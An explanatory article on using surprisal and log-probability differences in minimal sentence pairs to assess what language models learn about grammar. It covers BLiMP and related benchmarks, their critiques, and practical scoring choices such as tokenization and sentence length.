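# Surprisal as a measure of what a language model has learned: using and interpreting differences in per-token log-probability

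## Surprisal and the claims it is used to support

The surprisal of an event is the negative logarithm of its probability. A certain event has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal rises without limit as the event becomes less likely. Linguists and computer scientists use surprisal to study language models, which are trained to predict text and so assign a probability, and therefore a surprisal, to any string of words. Researchers compare the surprisals of two sentences that are identical except for one change that makes one of them ungrammatical (a minimal pair). If the ungrammatical sentence has the higher surprisal, they take this as a sign that the model is sensitive to the rule that the sentence breaks.

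Researchers disagree about how much a difference in log-probability proves about what a model has learned. A sentence can be improbable for many reasons besides breaking a rule of grammar. Linguists were arguing about probability and grammar decades before neural networks could write a coherent paragraph, and the present dispute repeats much of that argument.

### From tokens to the surprisal of a sentence

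A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, each of which may be a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. The models relevant here work from left to right, computing at each position a probability for every token in their vocabulary, given the tokens so far. Jumelet (2024), in *Finding Structure in Language Models*, distinguishes these "causal" models from "masked" ones, which fill a gap using the whole sentence as context. Researchers often use only base models, which have been trained just to predict text, because later training for chat or for following instructions shifts the probabilities.

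The log-probability of a token is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives it. Probabilities never exceed 1, so log-probabilities are always zero or negative. Surprisal is the same number with the sign turned round:

surprisal(wₜ) = −log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t, and the tokens after the vertical bar are the ones that precede wₜ. A logarithm to base 2 gives surprisal in bits, and the natural logarithm gives it in nats. For example, a model might give the four tokens of "The dog barks." the probabilities below. The numbers are made up, and are powers of two to keep the arithmetic simple.

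| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Surprisal in bits | Surprisal in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1/8 | 3 | 2.079 |
| dog | 1/64 | 6 | 4.159 |
| barks | 1/32 | 5 | 3.466 |
| . | 1/4 | 2 | 1.386 |
| Whole sentence | 1/65,536 | 16 | 11.090 |

In the row for "dog", the probability is 1/64. Since 64 is 2 to the sixth power, the base-2 log-probability is −6 and the surprisal is 6 bits. With the natural logarithm, the same probability gives a log-probability of −4.159 and a surprisal of 4.159 nats. The two units differ only in scale, with one bit equal to 0.693 nats.

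The bottom row comes from multiplying the four token probabilities to get the probability of the sentence, 1/8 × 1/64 × 1/32 × 1/4 = 1/65,536. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so the surprisal of the sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens, 3 + 6 + 5 + 2 = 16 bits.

Dividing the total by the number of tokens gives the per-token average, here 4 bits. Perplexity, a common measure of how well a model predicts text, is 2 raised to the power of that average. In the example it is 2⁴ = 16, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. When two sentences differ in length, comparing their totals can give a different result from comparing their averages.

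Changing one word gives the ungrammatical sentence "The dog bark." If "bark" has a probability of 1/512 after "The dog", which is 9 bits, and the full stop keeps its 2 bits, the total is 20 bits. The surprisal gap, which is the surprisal of the ungrammatical sentence minus that of the grammatical one, is 4 bits. Each bit doubles the probability ratio, so the grammatical sentence is 2⁴ = 16 times as probable. Gaps in real models can be smaller. According to *What can language models tell us about language?* (Futrell, 2026), GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, gives "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" about 3.25 times the probability of "The key to the cabinets are rusty", a gap of 1.7 bits.

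### Grammatical, acceptable, plausible, probable

Surprisal measures probability. Grammaticality, acceptability and plausibility often correlate with probability, but they are distinct from it and from each other, and a sentence can have one without the others.

Grammaticality is whether a sentence conforms to the rules of the language, however rare, odd or untrue it is. "The moons emerge" is grammatical and "The moon emerge" is not. Acceptability is how natural a sentence sounds to speakers. "The old man the walls" is grammatical ("the old" is the subject and "man" is the verb), but readers stumble over it, and many would reject it at first. Linguists cannot observe grammaticality directly, so they ask speakers which sentences sound acceptable and infer the rules from the answers, knowing that the answers also reflect other things, such as how hard a sentence is to read.

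Plausibility is how likely the situation described by a sentence is. "The cat barked" is grammatical but implausible, because cats do not bark. Probability is how likely the string of words is to occur. "He went to the store" and "Cordelia went to the store" are both grammatical and plausible, but Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* that a well-calibrated model should give the sentence with "He" the higher probability, because people seldom mention anyone named Cordelia.

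The best-known argument for keeping grammaticality and probability apart comes from the linguist Noam Chomsky's *Syntactic Structures* (1957), which compares the sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" with the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Neither string makes sense, and before 1957 nobody had much reason to produce either. But according to Jon Sprouse and colleagues, people easily recall the sentence after hearing it once or twice, whereas they reject the reversed string, say it in the flat tone of a list and have trouble remembering it even after several repetitions. According to the argument, if both strings have a probability close to zero, probability cannot be what separates them.

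The argument is weaker for this pair than it looks. Sprouse and colleagues concede that, based on the three-word sequences in each string, the reversed string is about 38 times less probable, a difference of a little over five bits. A neural model also separates strings of this kind, though not by much. Futrell gives GPT-2's probabilities for "Flavorless sour thoughts dream angrily" and its reversal as about 2⁻⁹⁰ and 2⁻⁹³, or surprisals of 90 and 93 bits.

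But probability does not track grammaticality in general, as another of Futrell's examples shows. GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical string "Snails died the old" a surprisal of about 49 bits, and the grammatical sentence "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 55 bits. The ungrammatical string is therefore about 64 times as probable, most likely because "crustaceans" and "expired" are rare words. Chomsky expected this, writing that anyone who ranked strings of a given length by how closely they approximate English statistically would find "both grammatical and ungrammatical sequences scattered throughout the list".

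People's own mistakes pull grammar and probability apart as well. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compare two sentences:

- "The key to the cabinets are on the table."
- A longer sentence, which opens "The key to the cabinets was so thoroughly rusted" and goes on to say that nobody could get the key into its lock.

The sentence about the table is ungrammatical, since "key" is singular and "are" is plural. But its content is ordinary, and speakers often make this slip when a plural noun such as "cabinets" comes just before the verb. The sentence about the rusted key is grammatical, but it is long, and few people will ever need to say it. A model that has learned accurately from real text, including its slips, should give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

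Wang and colleagues also give a GPT-2 result from an essay by Roger Levy, Yoon Kim and Danny Fox (2025), in which one sentence is 146 trillion times as probable as the other. As printed, the ratio favours the long sentence, which contradicts the point of the example and is almost certainly a mistake. The long sentence has 18 words and the short one has nine. A ratio of 146 trillion is about 47 bits, so if it favours the short sentence, the nine extra words add about five bits each on average, which is ordinary for a word. Length alone could therefore produce the whole difference, so the pair illustrates the problem well but doesn't provide a useful measurement.

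Hu and colleagues use a smaller example to show how to get round this. They cross "The" or "A" with "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges", which makes eight strings. Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". On average, GPT-2 gives these three a lower surprisal than the other five. Yet it gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People on Earth talk about one moon, so mentioning several raises surprisal more than the grammatical error does. Comparing "The moon emerge" with "The moon emerges" avoids this problem, because both are attempts to express the same content and only one is grammatical. For the same reason, the two sentences in a minimal pair should match in everything that affects probability (content, length, how common the words are) except the rule under test.

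### How the method developed

Psycholinguists, who study how people process language, used surprisal to explain reading times before anyone used it to study what neural networks had learned about grammar. In work going back to the 2000s, researchers proposed that less expected words take longer to read, and several later studies found that a word's reading time increases roughly linearly with its surprisal. The probabilities in this research already came from language models, so it was easy to start using such probabilities to study the models themselves.

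Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, tested LSTMs on verb agreement. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary. A present-tense English verb has to match its subject in number, even when other words come between them. The nearest noun before the verb usually has the same number as the subject, so a network can do well without finding the subject. Linzen and colleagues therefore paid special attention to attractors, which are nouns between the subject and verb that have the opposite number, like "cabinets" in "the key to the cabinets is".

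Linzen and colleagues trained networks directly on agreement, either to predict the verb's number or to judge whole sentences, and those networks did well. A network trained only to predict the next word made errors in 6.78% of cases, against 0.83% for the network trained to predict number, and did worse than even simple baselines that saw only the sentence's nouns. Linzen and colleagues concluded that learning to predict text was not enough by itself and that a network needed more direct training on agreement.

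Results from Kristina Gulordava and colleagues (2018) soon contradicted that conclusion. They also trained LSTMs only to predict the next word, then gave each network the beginning of a sentence and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms of the next verb. *Syntactic Structure from Deep Learning* (2020), a review, reports high accuracy in English, Hebrew, Italian and Russian, including on other kinds of agreement, such as between adjective and noun. According to *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), Gulordava and colleagues also tested the networks on nonsensical sentences, as Chomsky had used, so that the meaning of the words could not reveal the answer.

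In the same year, Rebecca Marvin and Tal Linzen tested networks on sentences written for the purpose instead of sentences found in text, which let them include constructions that are rare in ordinary writing. LSTMs did poorly on these constructions, including sentences like "The farmer that the parents love swims", where "swims" agrees with "farmer" even though "parents" is closer. This approach is now called targeted syntactic evaluation, and large benchmarks of minimal pairs have grown out of it.

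Richard Futrell and colleagues (2019) went further in the direction of psychology and treated language models as if they were participants in a reading experiment. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues, in *Learning Syntactic Structures from String Input*, explain why surprisal at one visible word can be evidence about structure that nobody sees. Their example is "The old man the walls" again, next to "The old manned the walls". The phrase "the walls" can hardly follow unless the word before it is a verb. Call that condition X, and call the words so far the context C. Then, to a close approximation:

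P(the walls | C) ≈ P(the walls | X, C) × P(X | C)

Taking negative logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the surprisal of "the walls" is its surprisal given the verb reading plus the surprisal of the verb reading. The first term should be about the same in both sentences, since "the walls" is about as likely to follow "man" as "manned" when both are verbs. Any difference between the sentences then comes from the second term, which depends on how strongly the context favours the verb reading. If a model gives this reading a probability of 1/16 after "The old man" and close to 1 after "The old manned", the surprisal of "the walls" should be about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous sentence. Psycholinguists call the words where such a difference should appear the critical region.

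### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim a surprisal gap can support is that the model is sensitive to a contrast, meaning that its probabilities shift in the right direction when a sentence breaks the rule. One pair is not enough to show this, because a model that assigned probabilities at random would still order half of all pairs correctly, and the gap in any single pair also depends on its particular words. Futrell's 1.7 bits for the cabinets, for instance, come from whole sentences with different subjects, "keys" in one and "key" in the other. Each of those words has its own surprisal, so some of the gap arises before the verb. Researchers therefore average over many sentences with different words, or measure surprisal only at the critical region.

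A stronger claim is that the model applies a general rule and will apply it to new cases. A model could be sensitive to agreement in most English sentences and still be following a shortcut, such as matching the verb to the nearest noun. It would handle "The dog barks" and fail on "The key to the cabinets is". Wilcox and colleagues make the same point about their garden-path pair, noting that a model that has learned the right generalization should show the gap, but so could a model that hasn't. Evidence for a rule has to come from sentences where the shortcuts give the wrong answer, such as those with attractors, or where memory of similar text doesn't help, such as nonsense sentences. Jumelet warns that targeted evaluations sometimes produce false positives, and that their strength depends on how good the researcher's set of alternative explanations is. The quality of that set is a matter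 of judgment and varies from one construction to the next.

The strongest claim is that the model represents grammaticality as something distinct from likelihood. The linguist Roni Katzir, a critic of language models as theories of human language, wrote in 2023 that the distinction is "entirely foreign" to them. A surprisal gap alone cannot refute this, because surprisal is just likelihood on a logarithmic scale. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, question whether probability differences are a specific marker of grammaticality. The worry is serious because language models also give lower probability to sentences that are grammatical but implausible, and often separate plausible from implausible sentences better than grammatical from ungrammatical ones. Hu and colleagues answer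 that the probability of a string reflects both what it expresses and whether it is well formed, so grammatical and ungrammatical strings can overlap in probability even in a model that has learned the grammar.

To avoid relying on probability, researchers look inside the model. Wang and colleagues made a damaged copy of each of 50,000 sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to tell the originals from the damaged copies. The probe beat the models' log-probabilities on established English tests of grammaticality. It did worse than log-probability on pairs of sentences that differ only in plausibility, as a detector of grammar should. Its scores were also only loosely related to log-probability. On one large benchmark, the rank correlation between the two was 0.23 to 0.31 across six models,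 where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones.

A low correlation does not quite settle whether such a probe detects grammaticality or some indirect measure of probability. In all the models that *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) examines, grammatical sentences get a higher probability on average than their ungrammatical partners, so a probe could score well by tracking probability alone. To break this link, the paper fits the probe on grammatical sentences from the least probable fifth of the pool and ungrammatical ones from the most probable fifth. A probe that only tracked probability should then drop to chance on new sentences.

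Jumelet points out that a probe can recover information that the model never uses in making its predictions, so even a probe that passes this check doesn't show that the model uses what the probe recovers. Testing that requires changing the activations and seeing whether the output changes. Futrell describes such an experiment for a narrower property, grammatical number. Researchers found the pattern of activation that marks a subject as plural and added it inside the network, and the verb form in the output changed accordingly. The same pattern also changed verb forms in other languages.

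## Building sentence pairs that differ in one rule

Researchers write minimal pairs by hand, generate them by the thousand from templates, or collect them from linguistics papers. How they build the pairs affects how informative a model's score is.

### A good pair and a bad one

Suppose the rule is subject–verb agreement. The researcher writes a grammatical sentence, then changes one word to break the rule:

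- The author near the guards is tired.
- The author near the guards are tired.

The sentences have the same length and differ only in the verb, and "is" and "are" are both very common. They also express the same content, since a reader would take "are" as a mistake. The word "guards" is an attractor, included to detect a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun.

The critical region here is the verb. The words before it are identical in both sentences, so a left-to-right model gives them the same surprisal, and any difference must arise at the verb or later. *Controlled Evaluation of Grammatical Knowledge in Mandarin Chinese Language Models* (2021) describes a common way to score such a pair. The model scores 1 if the surprisal gap at the critical region is positive and 0 otherwise, and its accuracy is the average score over many pairs.

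A model could still pass this pair without having learned agreement. If it gave "is" 3 bits and "are" 6 bits of surprisal after every subject, its gap would be 3 bits in the right direction. The remedy is to add the mirror image, "The authors near the guard are tired" against "The authors near the guard is tired", where the same model's gap would be −3 bits. SyntaxGym, a collection of hand-written tests, includes agreement tests of this kind. According to *CausalGym* (2024), a model has to give "is" a higher probability than "are" after "author" and a lower one after "authors".

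Pairs can also have flaws that are easy to miss when writing them. "The sheep near the gates are tired" looks like an agreement error but is grammatical if there are several sheep. The people who checked *RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian benchmark, were told to reject a pair if it was implausible, had two grammatical sentences, didn't isolate the intended feature, or changed more than one thing.

Hu and colleagues give an example of a bad pair from a set of examples in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry*. The grammatical sentence begins "The apples fell just a short fall to the lower deck" and adds that they were not badly bruised. Its ungrammatical partner is "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence." Both give a verb that normally takes no object an object made from the verb itself ("fell a fall", "emerged an emergence"), but they differ in topic and length, with 18 words in the first and six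 in the second. At about five bits a word, the extra twelve words add about 60 bits to the grammatical sentence's surprisal, probably far more than the grammatical error adds to the other's. A model could therefore have learned the rule perfectly and still give the ungrammatical sentence the higher probability.

The pair was good enough for its original purpose, since people rated each sentence separately. For comparing probabilities, a better match would be "The submarine emerged abruptly", which means nearly the same thing, although it is two words shorter. Hu and colleagues require the ungrammatical sentence to be a likely mistake by someone trying to say what the grammatical one means. As a rough filter, they discard the quarter of pairs in which turning one sentence into the other takes the most edits.

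### BLiMP

The most widely used collection is the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, or *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019). It has 67 sets of 1,000 English sentence pairs, and each set tests one specific contrast. The sets fall into 12 broader phenomena.

A script generates the pairs from templates that linguists wrote. Each template lists, in order, the kinds of words or phrases a sentence needs. A template for subject–verb agreement might list "these", a plural noun, a verb and a name. The script fills these slots from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, each labelled with its grammatical and semantic properties so that verbs get suitable subjects and objects. The two sentences in a pair have the same number of vocabulary entries and differ only in one entry or in word order.

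The table gives an example of each phenomenon, with the ungrammatical variant after the slash. It also gives the first published scores for GPT-2 (the version with 774 million parameters) and for people.

| Phenomenon | Sets | Example | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anaphor agreement ("herself", "themselves") | 2 | Many girls insulted themselves / herself. | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Argument structure (which verbs take an object) | 9 | Rose wasn't disturbing / boasting Mark. | 78.3% | 90.0% |
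| Binding (which noun "himself" can refer to) | 7 | Carlos said that Lori helped him / himself. | 80.1% | 87.3% |
| Control and raising (what "bound to" or "unable to" allows as subject) | 5 | There was bound / unable to be a fish escaping. | 80.5% | 83.9% |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 8 | Rachelle had bought that chair / chairs. | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Ellipsis (leaving out a noun) | 2 | … one important book and Stacey cleans a few / … one book and Stacey cleans a few important. | 86.6% | 85.0% |
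| Filler-gap (a question word and the gap it fills) | 7 | Brett knew what / that many waiters find. | 81.3% | 86.9% |
| Irregular forms | 2 | Aaron broke / broken the unicycle. | 84.1% | 97.0% |
| Island effects (phrases that a question word cannot leave) | 8 | Which bikes is John fixing? / Which is John fixing bikes? | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| Negative polarity items (words like "ever") | 7 | The truck has clearly / ever tipped over. | 78.9% | 88.1% |
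| Quantifiers | 4 | No boy knew fewer than / at most six guys. | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 6 | These casseroles disgust / disgusts Kayla. | 89.0% | 90.9% |

Some of these pairs match better than others. "Disgust" and "disgusts" are forms of the same verb, but "clearly" and "ever" mean different things, and so do "disturbing" and "boasting". In the last two pairs, the gap depends partly on how often people say each thing, a milder version of the problem with the apples and the submarine.

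A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher total log-probability to the acceptable sentence, and its score is the percentage of the 67,000 pairs it gets right. Guessing would score 50%. GPT-2 scored 81.5%, an LSTM 69.8%, and a 5-gram model 61.2%. The 5-gram model predicts each word from counts of how often it followed the previous four words. Every set counts equally, so argument structure, with nine sets, has more than four times the weight of ellipsis, with two.

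Because the method scores whole sentences, words after the error can affect the result. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". A model could give the first a higher probability even if it did not find "are" more likely than "is" after "The cats", because "numerous" is much more likely after "are" than after "is". Warstadt and colleagues also scored some of the sets at the critical word alone and got broadly similar averages, although one of their models did much worse on agreement and binding when they scored whole sentences.

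### Checking the labels with people

To check that speakers share the intended contrasts, Warstadt and colleagues showed 20 crowd workers five pairs from each set (335 pairs, or 0.5% of the benchmark) and asked them to choose the more acceptable sentence in each pair. The majority agreed with the label for 96.4% of the pairs, and individual workers agreed with it 88.6% of the time. Warstadt and colleagues kept a set only if the majority agreed with the label on at least four of its five pairs, which excluded two candidate sets.

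Some bad pairs got through. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, re-examined the released ratings of 348 pairs and found 19 for which no more than half of the workers had chosen the intended sentence. Workers split evenly, for example, between "James is pleasant to flee from" and "James is apt to flee from". A model that scored 100% would therefore agree with some labels that most people disagree with. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) also reports six pairs whose two sentences are identical.

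Human checking is slow and expensive, so Tang and Qu tested whether three language models could do it, using BLiMP and a Quebec French benchmark. When choosing between the sentences of a BLiMP pair, the models agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose label people rejected, compared with 47% for a single human judge.

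The models' false alarms can also make a test easier for other models. Tang and Qu had a model rate each sentence separately and flag any pair in which the intended sentence did not get the higher rating. They then tested ten other models on the pairs that people had accepted. Those models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on the flagged pairs than on the rest. Removing every flagged pair raised their average score by 5.6 points, while removing the same number at random made no difference. So the filter tended to remove pairs that are easy for people and hard for models.

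### Hand-written suites and pairs from linguistics papers

The tests in SyntaxGym come from *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models* (2020). *Assessing the Syntactic Capabilities of Transformer-based Multilingual Language Models* (2021) counts 34 English suites in six groups. The suites are much smaller than BLiMP's sets. *A Targeted Assessment of Incremental Processing in Neural Language Models and Humans* (2021) adapted 16 suites, each with only 20 to 25 items, and also tested people on them. With so few items, the writers could avoid implausible sentences.

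Each SyntaxGym sentence has marked regions, and each suite comes with a prediction about which regions should have higher surprisal in which versions. Most suites use four versions of each sentence instead of two, and a model has to satisfy several inequalities to pass. This makes passing by luck less likely, since a guessing model would satisfy two independent inequalities a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for one. Some suites also come in two forms, with and without extra words in the middle, to test whether a model still succeeds when the related words are further apart.

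Linguistics papers and textbooks also supply pairs. The LI-Adger dataset has 519 sentence types, 300 of them from *Linguistic Inquiry* and 219 from David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. Each type has eight sentences with the same structure and different words. The examples cover more of syntax than BLiMP does, and large groups of speakers have rated them.

Even so, a linguist's label can differ from people's ratings. The dataset pairs "Sarah counted the change accurately" with "Sarah accurately counted the change" and marks the second as ungrammatical. On a standardized scale where 0 is average, people rated the first 1.23 and the second 1.21.

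### Versions in other languages

*BLiMP-RO* (Popa, Feroiu and colleagues, 2026) lists similar benchmarks for Chinese, Japanese, Russian, Dutch, Turkish, Irish and Italian. The largest by number of languages is *MultiBLiMP 1.0* (2025), which covers 101 languages with more than 128,000 automatically built pairs, all testing agreement with the subject. Testing only agreement may make models look better at grammar than they are. *BLiMPPI* (2026) tests polarity items. In Icelandic, the six models it evaluates average 66.7% on these items, against 86.4% on MultiBLiMP's agreement pairs.

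In languages with rich morphology, changing a single word ending is often enough to make a sentence pair that differs in one rule. In *TatBLiMP* (2026), a benchmark for Tatar, the two sentences in each pair differ by one morpheme (a meaningful part of a word, such as a case ending), and the wrong form is always a real word. A native speaker checks every pair.

The way sentence pairs are built can affect scores, as in the Romanian benchmark. Popa and colleagues wrote 493 pairs by hand, and native speakers chose the intended sentence 96% of the time. Two multilingual models, with seven and nine billion parameters, each scored 82%. Popa and colleagues then used Claude Opus 5.5 to help generate 5,942 more pairs for the same phenomena, and on these the two models scored 90% and 91%. This fits Tang and Qu's finding that involving language models in building a benchmark can make it easier for other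 models. But the extra pairs may also have been easier because Popa and colleagues kept only those on which their human annotators agreed perfectly.

### Where BLiMP scores stand

*The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviews 337 articles on what transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models, learn about syntax. Of these, 25 report English BLiMP scores, and 11 of those break the scores down by phenomenon. The average score is 72%, lower than GPT-2's original 81.5%, because it includes many small or old models. It is therefore a poor guide to what a strong model can do.

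The best model equals or beats people in seven of the 11 categories that the review compares. Models do best on agreement, where the median score is above 85% in every category. They do worse where the rule also depends on meaning. The medians for binding, argument structure, control and raising, polarity items, quantifiers and island effects are all below 75%. Ellipsis seems to be an exception, since several models match or beat people on it, but BLiMP tests only a narrow kind whose errors may be easy to spot.

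The human scores that Warstadt and colleagues published for each category are for individual crowd workers, so a model that beats them has beaten the average worker. Individuals agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time, while the majority vote of 20 workers agreed 96.4% of the time. A model at 90% is therefore better than a typical worker answering quickly for a small payment, but worse than the workers' combined judgment.

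The review also includes no masked models trained on more than 30 billion tokens, and its data stop in July 2025. Graichen and colleagues found that masked models score about nine points higher than causal ones trained on the same amount of data, and the best model with complete results is RoBERTa large, a masked model from 2019. They cannot tell from these data whether the advantage persists in larger models.

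### Are template pairs too easy?

*Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists BLiMP among the official tests for the 2026 BabyLM Challenge, in which teams train models on limited amounts of text. In *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023) criticize the use of BLiMP to judge such models. They argue that template pairs are too uniform to show that a model has learned grammar, because many of them can be solved using word order.

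In four of BLiMP's six subject–verb agreement sets, the verb comes directly after its subject, so a model that tracks only neighbouring words could pass them. The other two put a distracting noun between the subject and the verb. In all six, though, the subject is the first noun in the sentence, so a model could pass by matching the verb to that noun.

In the first of two tests of BLiMP, Vázquez Martínez and colleagues trained two 5-gram models on speech addressed to children, one using words and the other parts of speech. They compared these with BabyBERTa, a small transformer trained on the same text. On about a third of BLiMP's sets, at least one of the 5-gram models beat BabyBERTa (21 of 67 sets in the paper's text, 23 in its summary table).

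This result is weaker than it sounds because BabyBERTa averaged only 60.7%, which was easy to beat. The word-based 5-gram model averaged 50.7%, no better than guessing, and the other 5-gram model averaged 37.9%. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also report that at least one of the two 5-gram models was right on 68.3% of pairs, but if two models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 75%.

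Their other test, which is more damaging to BLiMP, used a simple rule for each set that ignores grammatical structure, such as "choose the longer sentence" or "choose the sentence without the word 'ever'". The rules averaged 84.35%, more than GPT-2's original score, and were perfect on 14 sets. Choosing the sentence without "ever" gets every pair right in several of the polarity sets, and none of the rules for polarity items favours the sentence with "ever". A model that simply gave "ever" a low probability could do well on those sets.

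This shows only that a model could pass much of BLiMP without grammar. The critics chose each rule knowing the right answers, while a language model gets no labels and has to use the same probabilities for every set. Some of the rules also contradict each other. For example, two filler-gap sets require the sentence without a question word, and two related sets require the sentence with one. BabyBERTa scored 90.9% on one of the first kind and 29.1% on its counterpart, a pattern that a fixed preference for "that" over "what" or "who" would produce. Warstadt and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in their own models and warned against drawing conclusions from a single set. On the two subject–verb sets with a distracting noun, the critics' rules scored between 50% and 56%, barely better than guessing.

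Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend the LI-Adger dataset instead. They sorted it into 2,391 pairs and found that models fell further short of people on it than on BLiMP. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, did about as well as BabyBERTa once they corrected its scores for length and word frequency. The trigram model had an advantage, however, because it learned from 100 million words, while the main version of BabyBERTa learned from about five million.

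They also measured how consistently models score sentences with the same structure. Within each group of eight such sentences, human ratings varied by 0.288 standard deviations on average, while the neural models' scores varied by 0.451 to 0.554. They take this as a sign that the models do not judge sentences as people do.

Hu and colleagues reply that some of these pairs are matched so loosely that they can make a model look worse than it is, as with the submarine and the apples. The reply is convincing for the loose pairs, but Vázquez Martínez and colleagues describe their pairs as matched word for word, and neither paper reports how many of the 2,391 are loose. The reply also doesn't address the complaint that simple rules can solve template pairs.

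The same reasoning applies to the variation within groups. Eight sentences with the same structure but different words differ in meaning, so a model should give them different probabilities even if it treats their grammar identically. A fairer test would measure how much the surprisal gap varies across the eight matched pairs, since subtracting one sentence's surprisal from the other's removes most of the effect of what they share.

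## Computing the score, and the effect of sentence length

The arithmetic for scoring each sentence in a pair is simple, but it involves several choices that can change the result. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, compared six Norwegian models that differed only in their training data. They scored the models on the same tasks in two reasonable ways, and one ranking was largely the reverse of the other. The two ways differed in five respects, including the correction for length, so the comparison doesn't show which choice caused the reversal.

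### From a sentence to a number

For a left-to-right model, the procedure has four steps:

1. Split both sentences into tokens with the model's own tokenizer, the program that converts text into tokens.
2. Put the model's start token, a special marker for the beginning of a text, in front of each sentence. If the model's training did not use one, leave the first token out of the score.
3. Run each sentence through the model and look up the log-probability of every token, given the tokens before it. The model's output at each position is a prediction of the next token, so the probability of the fourth token is in the output at the third.
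4. Add up the log-probabilities over the whole sentence or over the critical region, and reverse the sign to get surprisal.

A left-to-right model predicts each token from the ones before it, so without a start token it has nothing from which to predict the first. In *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2024) computed the probability of each sentence given the start token for the OPT models. The Pythia models were trained without a start token, so they left the first token out of both the sum of log-probabilities and the sentence length, but still supplied it as context for the later tokens. Adding a start token that a model never saw in training could distort its predictions for the first few words.

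For most minimal pairs, this choice makes no difference. In the earlier example, "The dog barks." had a surprisal of 16 bits and "The dog bark." had 20. Leaving out "The", which has 3 bits in both, gives 13 and 17, so the gap is still 4 bits. The choice matters when the two sentences begin differently, as in "This author is tired" and "These author is tired". The score then includes how common "This" and "These" are as first words only if there is a start token, but the error raises the surprisal of "author" either way.

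The choice between scoring the whole sentence and scoring only the critical region has more consequences. Warstadt and colleagues describe two ways to score a critical word. A researcher can compare two words after the same beginning, such as "eats" and "eat" after "The cat", or the same word after two beginnings, such as "eats" after "The cat" and after "The cats". The second method has the advantage that the word's frequency and number of tokens are the same on both sides. Both methods leave out the later words, so they avoid the problem with "numerous" in the earlier cat example.

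However, critical-word scoring works only if the error becomes certain at exactly that word, and many of BLiMP's sets do not meet this condition. Whole-sentence scoring works for any pair. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* uses this method because it handles subject-verb and verb-subject sentences in the same way. Including the words after the critical word can also help a model. GPT-2 did better on BLiMP's binding sets, which test words such as "himself", with whole-sentence scores than with critical-word scores.

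### Words that split into several tokens

Tokenizers usually store common words whole and break rare ones into pieces. The surprisal of a split word is the sum of its pieces' surprisals, each given everything before it. *Token-length Bias in Minimal-pair Paradigm Datasets* (Ueda, Mita and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "vaporized", which is split into "vapor" and "ized". Their log-probabilities are −9.8 and −5.3, so the word's log-probability is −15.1.

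Summing can go wrong at the critical region if one form of a word is the beginning of the other. Suppose a tokenizer has a token for "bark" but splits "barks" into "bark" and "s". After "The dog", a model gives the token "bark" a probability of 1/16, and then gives "s" a probability of 7/8. The word "barks" then has a probability of 7/128, or about 4.2 bits of surprisal. The token "bark" alone has only 4 bits, so the ungrammatical form appears more probable.

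In fact, the model strongly favours "barks". The probability of 1/16 covers every word that begins with "bark", and at most an eighth of it is left for "bark" as a complete word, which therefore has a probability of at most 1/128 and a surprisal of at least 7 bits. Comparing the critical tokens alone could never favour "barks", however well the model had learned agreement. Including the token after the word, or scoring the whole sentence, solves this. If the next token is a full stop, its surprisal after "bark" is high because the model gave most of the probability there to "s".

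Averaging log-probability over a word's tokens is not a good solution. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) compares sums with averages for verbs that split into several tokens. After the early stages of training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher average log-probability than their one-token plurals, and the paper concludes that averaging overcorrects. The last token of a word is often easy to guess from the earlier ones, so it raises the average even when the word is a bad fit.

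### Scoring BERT-type models

A masked model such as BERT gives no left-to-right probabilities to add up, so researchers use the pseudo-log-likelihood instead. They hide one token of the sentence, read the log-probability that the model gives to the correct token, put it back, and repeat this for every token. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) gives the formula, in which the context for each token xᵢ is the rest of the sentence:

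PLL(x) = Σ log P(xᵢ | all tokens of x except xᵢ)

The model has to process a ten-token sentence ten times, whereas a left-to-right model processes it once. An error can also affect the score in more than one place. The paper's example pair is "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". In the ungrammatical sentence, "himself" is improbable after "patients", and "patients" is less probable when "himself" is visible.

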